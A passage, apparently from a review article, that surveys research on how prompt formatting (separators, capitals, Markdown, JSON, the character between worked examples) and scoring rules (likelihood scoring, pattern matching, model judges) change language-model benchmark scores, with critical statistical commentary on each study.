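To have something to compare the steering prompts with, Batorski and colleagues also gave the models plain commands that conflict with the usual task, such as "Always pick the first answer" on multiple-choice tests and "Always pick an even number" on GSM8K. This resembles the misleading instructions of the earlier studies, with the difference that the command is explicit. The table shows how often each model's answer satisfied the command:

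| Command | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option, GPQA | 51% | 63% | 71% | 92% |
| First option, OpenBookQA | 83% | 35% | 24% | 90% |
| First option, MMLU-Pro | 28% | 52% | 36% | 89% |
| Even number | 71% | 66% | 78% | 90% |
| Prime number | 13% | 14% | 17% | 66% |
| Number below 10 | 22% | 23% | 40% | 78% |

Qwen3.5-27B followed the command about nine times out of ten when it was simple. The three smaller models were erratic. OLMo-3-7B chose the first option for only 24% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a four-option elementary science test, which is about the rate expected if it ignored the command. Some of the higher figures may also be partly due to a bias toward the letter A.

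Batorski and colleagues do not report how often the correct answers are even, prime or below 10, so the figures for numbers lack a baseline. The three smaller models gave a prime number 13% to 17% of the time, and the disguised prompts produced about 15% for all four models, as one would expect if the models were mostly just solving the problems. Batorski and colleagues write that plain commands usually steer numbers less well than disguised prompts. In their results, each type of prompt works better in six of the twelve comparisons, and the plain command works much better in all three comparisons with Qwen3.5-27B.

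Another instruction was to pick the most incorrect answer. Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 95% of OpenBookQA right, and with this instruction it got 92% wrong. On GPQA it got only 71% wrong, while random guessing among four options would get 75% wrong. Deliberately choosing a wrong answer requires some idea of the right one, so a low rate of wrong answers on hard questions can come from ignorance as well as disobedience. The command to pick the first option avoids this problem of separating competence from compliance, because a model can follow it without knowing the answer.

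Qwen3.5-27B differs from OLMo-3-7B in training as well as size, so its greater obedience cannot be attributed to size alone. Neither Batorski and colleagues nor Krishna Kumar tested the leading commercial models of 2026. An explicit "always" is easier to recognise as an order than a stray question about grammar between two sentences. The newest model tested with that kind of question in these studies was the 2023 version of GPT-4.

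## Separators, capital letters and spacing

Sclar and colleagues wrote a program, FormatSpread, to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on prompt format alone. For a given model and task, it generates many equivalent formats and searches for the ones with the highest and lowest accuracy.

### How FormatSpread generates formats

FormatSpread assembles a format from fields. A basic field has a descriptor *d*, such as "Passage", then a separator *s*, such as a colon and a space, and then a slot for the text. A function *f* sets the capitals of the descriptor:

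$$B_1(d, s, f) = f(d)\; s\; \langle \text{text} \rangle$$

A second rule joins several fields with a connecting string *c*, such as a comma or a line break:

$$B_2(X_1, \dots, X_n, c) = X_1\, c\, X_2\, c \dots c\, X_n$$

A third rule produces numbered lists, which the program needs for answer options. Together the rules can vary six features:

| Feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Separator after the descriptor | Colon, double colon, dash, line break |
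| Capitals | Passage, PASSAGE, passage |
| String between fields | Space, comma, line break, double bar |
| Numbering | 1, A, a, I, i |
| Brackets around the number | (A), A), [A], <A> |
| Space before the number | None, one, two, a tab |

FormatSpread considers only formats equivalent to a task's original one, meaning those with the same descriptors and the same arrangement of fields. Separators that match in the original change together, and if the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the labels in the instruction change too. The rest of the instruction, the worked examples and their order stay the same. In a manual check, fewer than a fifth of the resulting formats contained an unusual combination, such as a full stop followed by a semicolon.

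### Searching for the best and worst format

If *m*(*p*) is a model's accuracy with format *p*, the spread over *n* formats is

$$\max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers for a single task. FormatSpread avoids most of this work by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown odds without wasting many plays on bad ones.

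The method, called Thompson sampling, keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. After *N*ᵢ questions with format *i*, of which the model got *S*ᵢ right, a round has three steps:

1. For every format, draw a random value θᵢ from its current distribution, Beta(αᵢ + *S*ᵢ, βᵢ + *N*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ).
2. Pick the format with the highest draw and test it on *B* new questions.
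3. If the model gets *r* of them right, add *r* to that format's *S* and *B* to its *N*.

The starting values α and β come from the accuracy of the original format. If that accuracy is 60%, every format starts at Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 60%. A format that then gets 15 of its first 20 questions right moves to Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 69%, and the program will pick it more often. Formats with few tests have wide distributions, so the program sometimes gets its highest draw from one of them and tests it again. The program spends half of its budget looking for the best format and the other half looking for the worst. In the second half, it keeps the counts from the first half and picks the format with the lowest draw.

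With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread, averaged over 31 tasks. Dividing the questions evenly among the formats came within 4 points. Another standard method, which picks the format with the highest plausible accuracy, came within only 11 points.

### Spread on 53 tasks

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. Of these, 19 were multiple-choice and 34 were other classification tasks. The prompts contained one or five worked examples. There were two main settings, which differ in more than the models:

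| Models | Formats per task | Scoring | Median spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Falcon models | 10 | Likelihood | 7.5 points |
| Llama-2-70B | 320 | Likelihood | 17.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 320 | Written answer | 6.4 points |

In the ten-format setting, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points for every Llama 2 model tested, and several had a spread of more than 70. Larger models, instruction tuning and additional examples did not remove the effect. The search for Llama-2-70B covered 32 times as many formats, so its 17.1 points are not evidence that larger models are more sensitive. GPT-3.5 had a lower median spread than Llama-2-70B over the same number of formats, though it was scored differently, and its largest spread was still 56 points.

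Some of the largest differences came from a single change. In these examples, `{}` marks the slot for the text and `\n` a line break:

| Lower-scoring format | Higher-scoring format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| `passage:{}\n answer:{}` | `passage {}\n answer {}` | 4.3% / 82.6% |
| `Passage::{} Answer::{}` | `Passage:: {} Answer:: {}` | 7.6% / 63.8% |
| `input:: {} \n output:: {}` | `input::{} \n output::{}` | 41.8% / 61.6% |
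| `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}` | `comment: {} answer: {}` | 61.4% / 71.4% |

The first row shows the stereotype task, which has four possible labels, so random guessing would score 25%. The score of 4.3% may mean that the format made Llama-2-7B give nearly every passage the same label, which was rarely correct. With a different scoring method, the version with colons does better. In the next two rows, adding a space after the double colon helped on one task and hurt on another.

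Sclar and colleagues chose these examples because the differences are large. When they sampled 30 single format changes for each of the 53 tasks, only 11% changed accuracy by at least 5 points under likelihood scoring. Most small format changes therefore have little effect, but nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

### How much of a spread is chance

Spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores across formats, so adding formats tends to widen it and cannot narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. They therefore call their ten-format figures lower bounds.

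Sampling noise has the opposite implication, because it makes the observed spread larger than the true one. A model with a true accuracy of 60% will not score exactly 60% on 1,000 random questions. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 points. Suppose that ten formats are all equally good and that an experimenter tests each on its own 1,000 questions. The highest and lowest of ten such estimates lie about 3.1 standard errors apart on average, so the spread would be about 4.8 points by chance. For 320 formats it would be about 9 points, which is more than GPT-3.5's median.

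The actual noise is smaller because every format is tested on the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every format's score, so the spread stays much the same. The noise comes only from questions that the model gets right with one format and wrong with another. Suppose ten equally good formats are tested on 1,000 questions, and any two of them differ in this way on 10% of the questions. Chance would then produce a spread of only about 2.2 points, which would explain some of a typical 7.5-point spread but almost none of a 78-point gap.

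With likelihood scoring, the differences between formats on the tested questions are exact. Noise adds uncertainty about whether the same formats would also differ on new questions of the same kind.

The standard deviation across formats is a useful complement to spread because it doesn't systematically grow with the number of formats. Sclar and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with 500 formats on 30 tasks, and the median standard deviation was about 4 points. Two researchers who each picked a format at random would therefore typically get results 4 or 5 points apart. Some of that difference is noise, because each format was tested on only 250 questions.

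### No format is best for every model

Differences of this size can change which of two models seems better. Sclar and colleagues took cases in which one model beat another by at least 2 points with one format, and checked how often the other model won by at least 2 points with a different format. This happened 14% of the time, both for Llama-2-13B versus Llama-2-70B and for Llama-2-7B versus Falcon-7B. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, so noise does not explain them all.

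Comparing models on one fixed format can be unfair, because the format may suit one model better than another. When one of two formats worked better for Llama-2-7B, it also worked better for Llama-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sclar and colleagues tested whether a good format could be found by making one change at a time and keeping the changes that help. On 24 tasks, they sampled chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. If accuracy varied smoothly with format, it would often rise twice or fall twice along a chain. It did so in 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Three values in random order would do so a third of the time, because two of their six possible orders are steadily rising or falling. If each change had an independent effect and the effects added up, the figure would be about half.

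Accuracy may vary somewhat more smoothly across formats than these figures suggest. Each accuracy was measured on 250 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, and most single changes have effects of less than 5 points. Noise alone could hide many real trends. The same noise would mislead anyone who searched in this way, so the practical warning still holds.

Most features also have no best setting. In the test with 500 formats, Sclar and colleagues looked for features where the accuracy ranges of two settings did not overlap, ignoring outliers. The separator after the descriptor had such an effect on 22% of the 31 tasks, the numbering style on 10%, the string between fields on 1%, and capitals, brackets and the space before the number on none. Capitals can matter within a particular format, as they did with "COMMENT" and "comment", but they are a poor predictor of a format's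 accuracy on their own.

### Reading the format from the model's internal state

The format's effect on accuracy is hard to predict, but the format itself is easy to identify from the model's internal representation of the prompt. Just before it produces its first token, a model represents the whole prompt as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-2-7B). Sclar and colleagues reduced this list to its 100 main directions of variation and trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten formats the prompt used. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on each of the 31 tasks, compared with 10% for guessing.

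This is not very surprising, since the prompt ends with part of its format. The formats were also easier to tell apart on tasks with a larger spread. When the classifier had only the two main directions, the correlation was 0.42 with one worked example and 0.56 with five. A format that shifts the internal state more may also shift the answers more, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation in spread unexplained.

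### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, changed the layout of the whole prompt. They wrote each prompt as plain text, in Markdown (which marks headings with number signs), and in YAML and JSON, two notations for structured data. They tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six benchmarks. The table shows three of these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The first figure is for MMLU:

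| Format | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (32k) | GPT-4 (1106 preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.5% / 40.2% | 80.6% / 76.2% | 81.0% / 82.9% |
| Markdown | 50.0% / 54.3% | 81.3% / 75.6% | 81.3% / 86.6% |
| YAML | 56.4% / 42.7% | 81.2% / 68.3% | 80.8% / 85.4% |
| JSON | 59.7% / 59.8% | 77.8% / 22.0% | 73.9% / 86.6% |

On MMLU, JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5 and the worst for both versions of GPT-4. The best formats were largely the same for the two versions of GPT-3.5, but there was little overlap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

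GPT-4 scored 22% on HumanEval with JSON because in most cases it wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing the code, so the score does not mean that JSON made it worse at programming. The newer preview version did not stop early.

He et al. conclude that larger models are more robust. The preview version was the most stable of the four, with an average deviation from its mean score of less than 4% on every benchmark. But OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, and they also differ in training, so size may not be the reason. Some of the differences are also smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that GPT-3.5 varies by up to 40% in code translation, but the largest gap in the detailed results for that task is between 66.5 and 78.4 on a scale of similarity to a reference translation.

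GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to only 16% of MMLU questions in Markdown and JSON. This figure probably compares the full wording of the responses. If it compared only the chosen options, it should be at least about 30%, because with accuracies of 50% and 60%, both formats would lead to the right option that often even if their successes were unrelated.

These layouts differ in more than symbols. For one task, the plain-text prompt includes "The following sentence is from a financial document", while the other versions use "You will be given a sentence from a financial document" and divide the instructions into separate items. The changes are small, but FormatSpread's grammar would not allow them. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from wording and order.

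Later studies also found no universally best layout. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 answered questions about tables best when the table was in HTML, GPT-3.5 when it was in tab-separated columns and GPT-4o mini when it was in Markdown. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found mostly small and inconsistent differences between Markdown and plain text in newer models, with large gaps mainly in very long prompts.

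### The character between worked examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, namely the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. Whichever character they chose stood directly between one example's answer and the next question. Besides MMLU, they used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The spreads for four instruction-tuned models were:

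| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The abstract gives the variation on MMLU as "±23%", but the figures are the full range from the lowest score to the highest. The effect depends strongly on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B varied by over 23 points on MMLU and by less than 2 on ARC-Challenge. The larger Llama model was slightly more stable than the smaller one on two benchmarks and less stable on the third.

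Several of these spreads come from a single character. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2-9B scored 65% with a question mark and between 79% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 characters. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 69.7% with a line break and between 59% and 62% with each of the others. GPT-4o had the largest spread of any model on MMLU, 45.6 points. It scored lowest with the question mark, at 33%, but between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 characters. Su and colleagues had to write their own rule to extract GPT-4o's answers, which may have affected the result.

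The question mark gave the lowest score in six of the 13 combinations of model and benchmark. If the characters were interchangeable, we would expect this in fewer than one combination on average. A question mark right after an answer can suggest doubt about it, so this character may carry meaning. The line break and the exclamation mark were usually the best choices for the open models, and Su and colleagues recommend them. The advice doesn't apply to GPT-4o, which had its third-lowest score with the exclamation mark.

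They also write that one can put any model in the lead by changing this character. Their detailed MMLU results support this only if different models get different characters. When the three smaller models all get the same one, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other five. An evaluator who uses one character for all three can therefore change which of those two leads, but can't put Llama-3.1-8B first.

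As a remedy, Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that names the separating character. This raised average accuracy for all three models they tried, including from 30% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA. They describe this as greater robustness, but the spread in accuracy between characters shrank in only five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 to 46 points because accuracy rose much more with some characters than with others.

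Their other remedy was to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B on data with randomly chosen separators. They judge it a failure, but the comparison could hardly have shown a success, because the model had almost no sensitivity to separators after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Its MMLU scores across all 30 characters then lay within 1.2 points of each other, compared with a spread of 2.2 points after fine-tuning with random separators.

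### Proposed explanations

One possible cause is the way models divide text into tokens. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that a small change in spacing at the end of a prompt can shift the boundaries between tokens and drastically alter a model's behaviour. `Answer:` looks the same to a reader with or without a final space, but the model may receive different tokens. This could explain some effects of spacing, but it is a less natural explanation for the effects of replacing A and B with I and II, which visibly changes the text.

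Su and colleagues suggest that a good separator directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt. They tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B look up a word in a list of pairs, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They also scored the influence of the word the model needed to find by removing parts of the prompt and measuring how the output changed. This score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. But a model that looks up the right entry must depend on that entry, so the higher score may only reflect the model's success, without explaining why the line break led to it.

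Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for the cause in attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output of some heads names the task when translated into words. If a prompt asks for antonyms, the output includes "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples of it. They were more active in prompts that led to correct answers, and artificially strengthening them made some failed prompts succeed. An unhelpful format might activate the right heads too weakly. However, the experiments varied the wording and the examples, so they do not establish that a missing colon has this effect.

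A more mathematical account comes from Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They treat a model as a smooth function of its internal state *h*. For two equivalent prompts with states *h*₀ and *h*₁, the difference in the log probability of an answer *y* is then approximately limited by

$$|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

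The first factor on the right measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the state, and the second measures the distance between the two prompts inside the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, this distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu had expected a good classifier to move equivalent inputs closer together, as an image classifier did with pictures of the same kind through most of its layers. They also found that the choice of template usually affected the model's raw output scores more than the choice of question did.

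A high limit allows large differences but doesn't show that they occur. The approximation is also reliable only when the two states are close together. Liu and Chu do report that the limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Making the two states identical at one layer also reduced the sensitivity, but this would be expected under almost any explanation. They tested only small models, with at most 4 billion weights.

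## How scoring rules create or hide format effects

A change of format can lower a model's score even when its answer stays the same, because the scoring rule may not count the answer in its new form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. The paper makes a good case against likelihood scoring on multiple-choice tests. But some formats also change what a model writes, and a different scoring rule can't remove that effect.

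### One answer under three scoring rules

One template that Hua and colleagues used lists four options, A to D, and asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose B is correct and the model would reply "I have chosen option B."

Likelihood scoring ignores that reply. If the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters directly after the prompt, a model that follows the instruction will give nearly all of its probability to "I", perhaps 0.98, with 0.008 for "A" and 0.005 for "B". The rule then selects A and marks the model wrong, although the model was very unlikely to write either letter next.

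Pattern matching scores the written reply, so the result depends on the pattern. Suppose the correct answer is B and the reply gives it without the label "Answer:". A rule that looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter marks that reply wrong. A rule that takes the first capital letter from A to D can find the B, but it would take A from "A careful reading points to B."

In the third method, another language model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply matches the reference answer. A competent judge would accept all of these replies.

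Format can also affect the scores of free-text answers. The usual scoring rule for NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, measures how many words the reply shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so a correct answer gets half credit.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, examined methods for extracting models' answers on multiple-choice tests. They found that traditional scoring often underestimates what models can do, and that language models used to extract answers make systematic errors of their own. They also describe a trade-off in which a strict answer format makes extraction easier but leaves the model less freedom to reason before it answers.

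### The case that sensitivity is an artifact

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. Four models were open (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The templates vary more than FormatSpread's because they change the wording of the instruction as well as the layout. Some of the NarrativeQA templates imitate a game show or a crime novel.

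On three multiple-choice benchmarks, one study compared likelihood scoring with using Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge written answers. With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

Guessing among four options would produce a score at the low end of that range. Several templates must have scored badly to produce such a large standard deviation, because eleven scores of 90% and one of 25% would give only 18 points. Five of the twelve templates ask for a phrase such as "The answer is" before the choice, and four label the options with numbers instead of letters. Either feature could cause a rule that compares bare letters to fail, but Hua and colleagues do not report which templates scored lowest.

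They also measured whether the templates rank the models in the same order. For each pair of templates, they computed Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

where *K* is the number of models and *d*ₖ is the difference between model *k*'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The averages over all pairs were:

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
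|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first two numeric columns give the fair comparison. On ARC-Challenge the improvement is large. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8, so the average would be 0.92 if about 40% of the template pairs differed by one such swap. The swapped models are probably Llama-3.1 and Ministral, because their average scores under the judge were close (82.6% and 83.5%) and each varied by about a point. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the order of the four open models was still rather unstable under the judge. The correlation for all seven models is much higher because it includes three commercial models, which probably scored well above the rest and so kept their places in the ranking.

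A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule that checks whether two expressions are algebraically equal gave an average correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. However, the MATH templates also varied less. Most of the changes were to labels such as "Problem" and "Solution", and some templates differed only in their worked examples.

The multiple-choice comparison changes both what is scored and how it is scored, because the judge reads written answers and likelihood scoring does not. Hua and colleagues did not try pattern matching on the same written answers, and a simple rule that finds the chosen letter might have done nearly as well as the judge. Their results therefore show that likelihood scoring exaggerates sensitivity on these tests, but they do not show how much of the improvement requires a judge.

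The effect also appears in an earlier model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Switching from the older scoring to the judge cut its standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Scoring therefore probably also inflated some of the spreads that Sclar and colleagues found with likelihood scoring for Llama 2. This is not certain, because Hua and colleagues used different tasks and the chat version of the model.

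### Answers that flip behind a stable average

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If a new template turns 50 wrong answers into right ones and 50 right answers into wrong ones, accuracy stays the same.

Hua and colleagues have data on this, from a check they ran to validate the judge. For each benchmark they took 50 questions and one model's answers under all twelve templates, and three students marked each answer as right or wrong. The table shows the share of questions for which the verdict was the same under every template:

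| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all twelve templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

On about a quarter of the questions, then, switching templates changed at least once whether the model was right, and on GPQA Diamond the share was about half. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the models always chose their most probable next token. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

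Their small standard deviations are compatible with many unstable answers. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's correctness changed on 14% of the 50 questions. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 questions are unstable in this way and that each template settles each of them by a coin toss. The number of correct answers would then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{140 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 5.9$$

which is 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The observed figure was 0.5.

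The test for a stable question is strict, since one deviation in twelve is enough to fail it, but a question that the model gets wrong every time still counts as stable. On MATH, some of the changes may come from the different worked examples. With only 50 questions per benchmark, each percentage is uncertain by several points.

A stable average can be enough for ranking models, but not for someone who asks a single hard science question, because rewording the question may change whether the answer is right. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) also cites a study by Romanou and colleagues that attributes up to half of a model's performance variance to prompt changes that keep the meaning.

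### Outputs that the scorer cannot read

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how often a format leads to an answer that the scoring program cannot extract. He tested four models on seven benchmarks with five "wrappers", each specifying a different form for the response: only the answer, a JSON object, labelled fields with markers around them, labelled fields without markers, or some reasoning followed by a final line. With 200 questions per benchmark and five random repetitions, this produced 140,000 outputs.

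The index in the title is the spread in accuracy across the wrappers. A second index is the corresponding spread in the share of outputs with an extractable answer. Both are averages over the seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in extractable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

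Microsoft's Phi-4 illustrates the cause. The JSON wrapper forbids Markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's outputs began with a Markdown code fence, a row of backticks that opens a block of code. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the outputs, and Phi-4 scored 0.7%. Its accuracy on the same questions was many times higher with another wrapper.

Across all combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 with the share of answers that could be extracted. After allowing for differences between models, benchmarks and wrappers, each additional percentage point of extractable answers was associated with 0.82 more points of accuracy. Mehta concludes that many of the differences come from whether a machine can read the output. Part of the correlation is built into the scoring, because the program counts unreadable outputs as wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed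 the share of readable outputs. Stronger evidence comes from Qwen-2.5-72B, whose outputs were almost always readable and whose accuracy barely varied between wrappers.

Some wrappers raised accuracy even when nearly all outputs were readable, which Mehta takes as a sign that format can affect reasoning too. His design makes this hard to judge. He limited every output to 24 tokens, too short for much reasoning even under the wrapper that asks for it. He also added blank space to make the prompts equally long, but spacing can itself change a model's answers. Finally, asking for JSON changes the task slightly, unlike replacing a colon with a dash in a prompt.

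### A prompt that made a strong model look hopeless

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found a scoring failure while trying to reproduce a result from Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues had reported that language models got better at mathematics when a small network, the router, chose which layers to skip or repeat for each question.

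The published prompt asks for only the final answer, "formatted strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`", and the evaluation stops the model after 50 tokens. Westerhoff and colleagues ran this prompt on 10,000 questions from DART-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. They found that Qwen3-8B often copied the placeholder and replied `\boxed{ANSWER}`. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-32B usually began to reason in prose and reached the token limit before writing a boxed answer.

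They then added one trivial solved example, "What is 1+1?" with the boxed answer 2, and kept the rest of the wording. An unusable output in this table is one with no box or with the copied placeholder:

| Model | Published prompt, unusable | Published prompt, accuracy | With example, unusable | With example, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 3.0% | 16.3% | 2.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 22.6% |
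| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.4% | 0.5% | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.5% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

With the published prompt, Llama-3.2-3B seems far better at mathematics than Qwen3-32B, a model about ten times its size. With the example, the order reverses, though the example could hardly have taught any mathematics. Qwen3-32B reached 51.4% with another prompt in the same comparison.

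The token limit also lowered scores. Even with the solved example in its prompt, Qwen3-32B scored only 5.6% on the hardest fifth of the questions when limited to 50 tokens, compared with 37.0% when limited to 1,024. On ASDiv, a set of simpler word problems, Qwen2.5-3B with the published prompt scored 0.4% with a 50-token limit and 89.8% with a 512-token limit. A longer limit also gives a model room to reason, so format does not explain all of these gains.

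The failure also explains some of the router's apparent success. When Westerhoff and colleagues tested the router with the published prompt, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by up to 13.5 points. A single fixed choice of layers, applied to every question, raised it by up to 43 points. All of these gains came from questions on which the unmodified model had given no usable answer. The model scored higher because it now put its answer in a box, not because it reasoned better. Once the prompt included the solved example, neither method helped any model noticeably.

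The original evaluation may have been less affected by this. Li and colleagues reported 17.7% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B on their easiest questions. Westerhoff and colleagues got 0.0% with the same prompt, and 1.4% when they added the conversation markers used in the published code. They could not explain this gap or the gains reported for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE, two models that rarely failed on format.

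A model judge would not have corrected these scores, because neither a copied placeholder nor a sentence that stops halfway through a calculation contains an answer. In these cases the prompt and the token limit changed what the model wrote, so Hua and colleagues' explanation does not apply.

### When a format failure is a real failure

Whether a wrongly formatted answer deserves a zero depends on what the score is for. If another program has to read the output, a code fence that crashes the program is a real fault, and a judge that overlooks it will overestimate how well the system works. If the score is meant to measure mathematical ability, the same zero is a measurement error. Mehta recommends reporting the share of readable outputs alongside accuracy so that readers can distinguish formatting failures from wrong answers. Developers can also force a model to produce valid JSON by blocking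 any token that would break the format, so a model that fails under a plain request may not fail in a finished product.

It is not always clear whether the model or the prompt is at fault. Phi-4 broke an explicit rule against Markdown, but Qwen3-8B followed a badly written instruction too literally and copied the word "ANSWER". Most people would understand that the word stands for a number, so copying it does reveal a weakness, though not in mathematics.

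### What a model judge may forgive

Judges can also be too generous. Suppose a response to a geography question argues for Europe, the correct answer, but ends by choosing the option for Africa. A scorer could reasonably take the answer from the reasoning, take it from the final line, or reject the response as inconsistent. A judge might also solve the question itself instead of checking which option the response chose, and so credit the model with an answer it never gave.

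The judge in Hua and colleagues' study was told to ignore any explanation and consider only the final choice. This suits a comparison with ordinary multiple-choice scores, but it means that a correct letter counts even if the model reached it by faulty reasoning. The students had to mark ambiguous answers wrong, while the judge's published prompt contains no such rule. The judge and the students still agreed closely, scoring 0.92 overall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also often disagreed with each other.

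Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the ARC-Challenge results, except for Gemini's. Gemini's accuracy varied across templates by 2.0 points when Gemini itself was the judge and by 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was, so some of its apparent sensitivity must have come from the judge.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks. In one task, for example, the judge had to say whether a statement was "factually correct" in one wording and "accurate" in the other. They gave each judge each wording twice to measure its ordinary inconsistency, which they subtracted from the effect of the wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the threshold they had set for a meaningful effect. The largest effect, about three times the next largest,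 was on rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

Checking a reply against a reference answer is easier than any of these tasks, so the judges in Hua and colleagues' study were probably more stable. They also used the same instructions for every template, so a quirk in the wording of those instructions would mostly shift all the scores together rather than change the spread. The risk is greater when a judge has no reference answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven of ten, though ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate.

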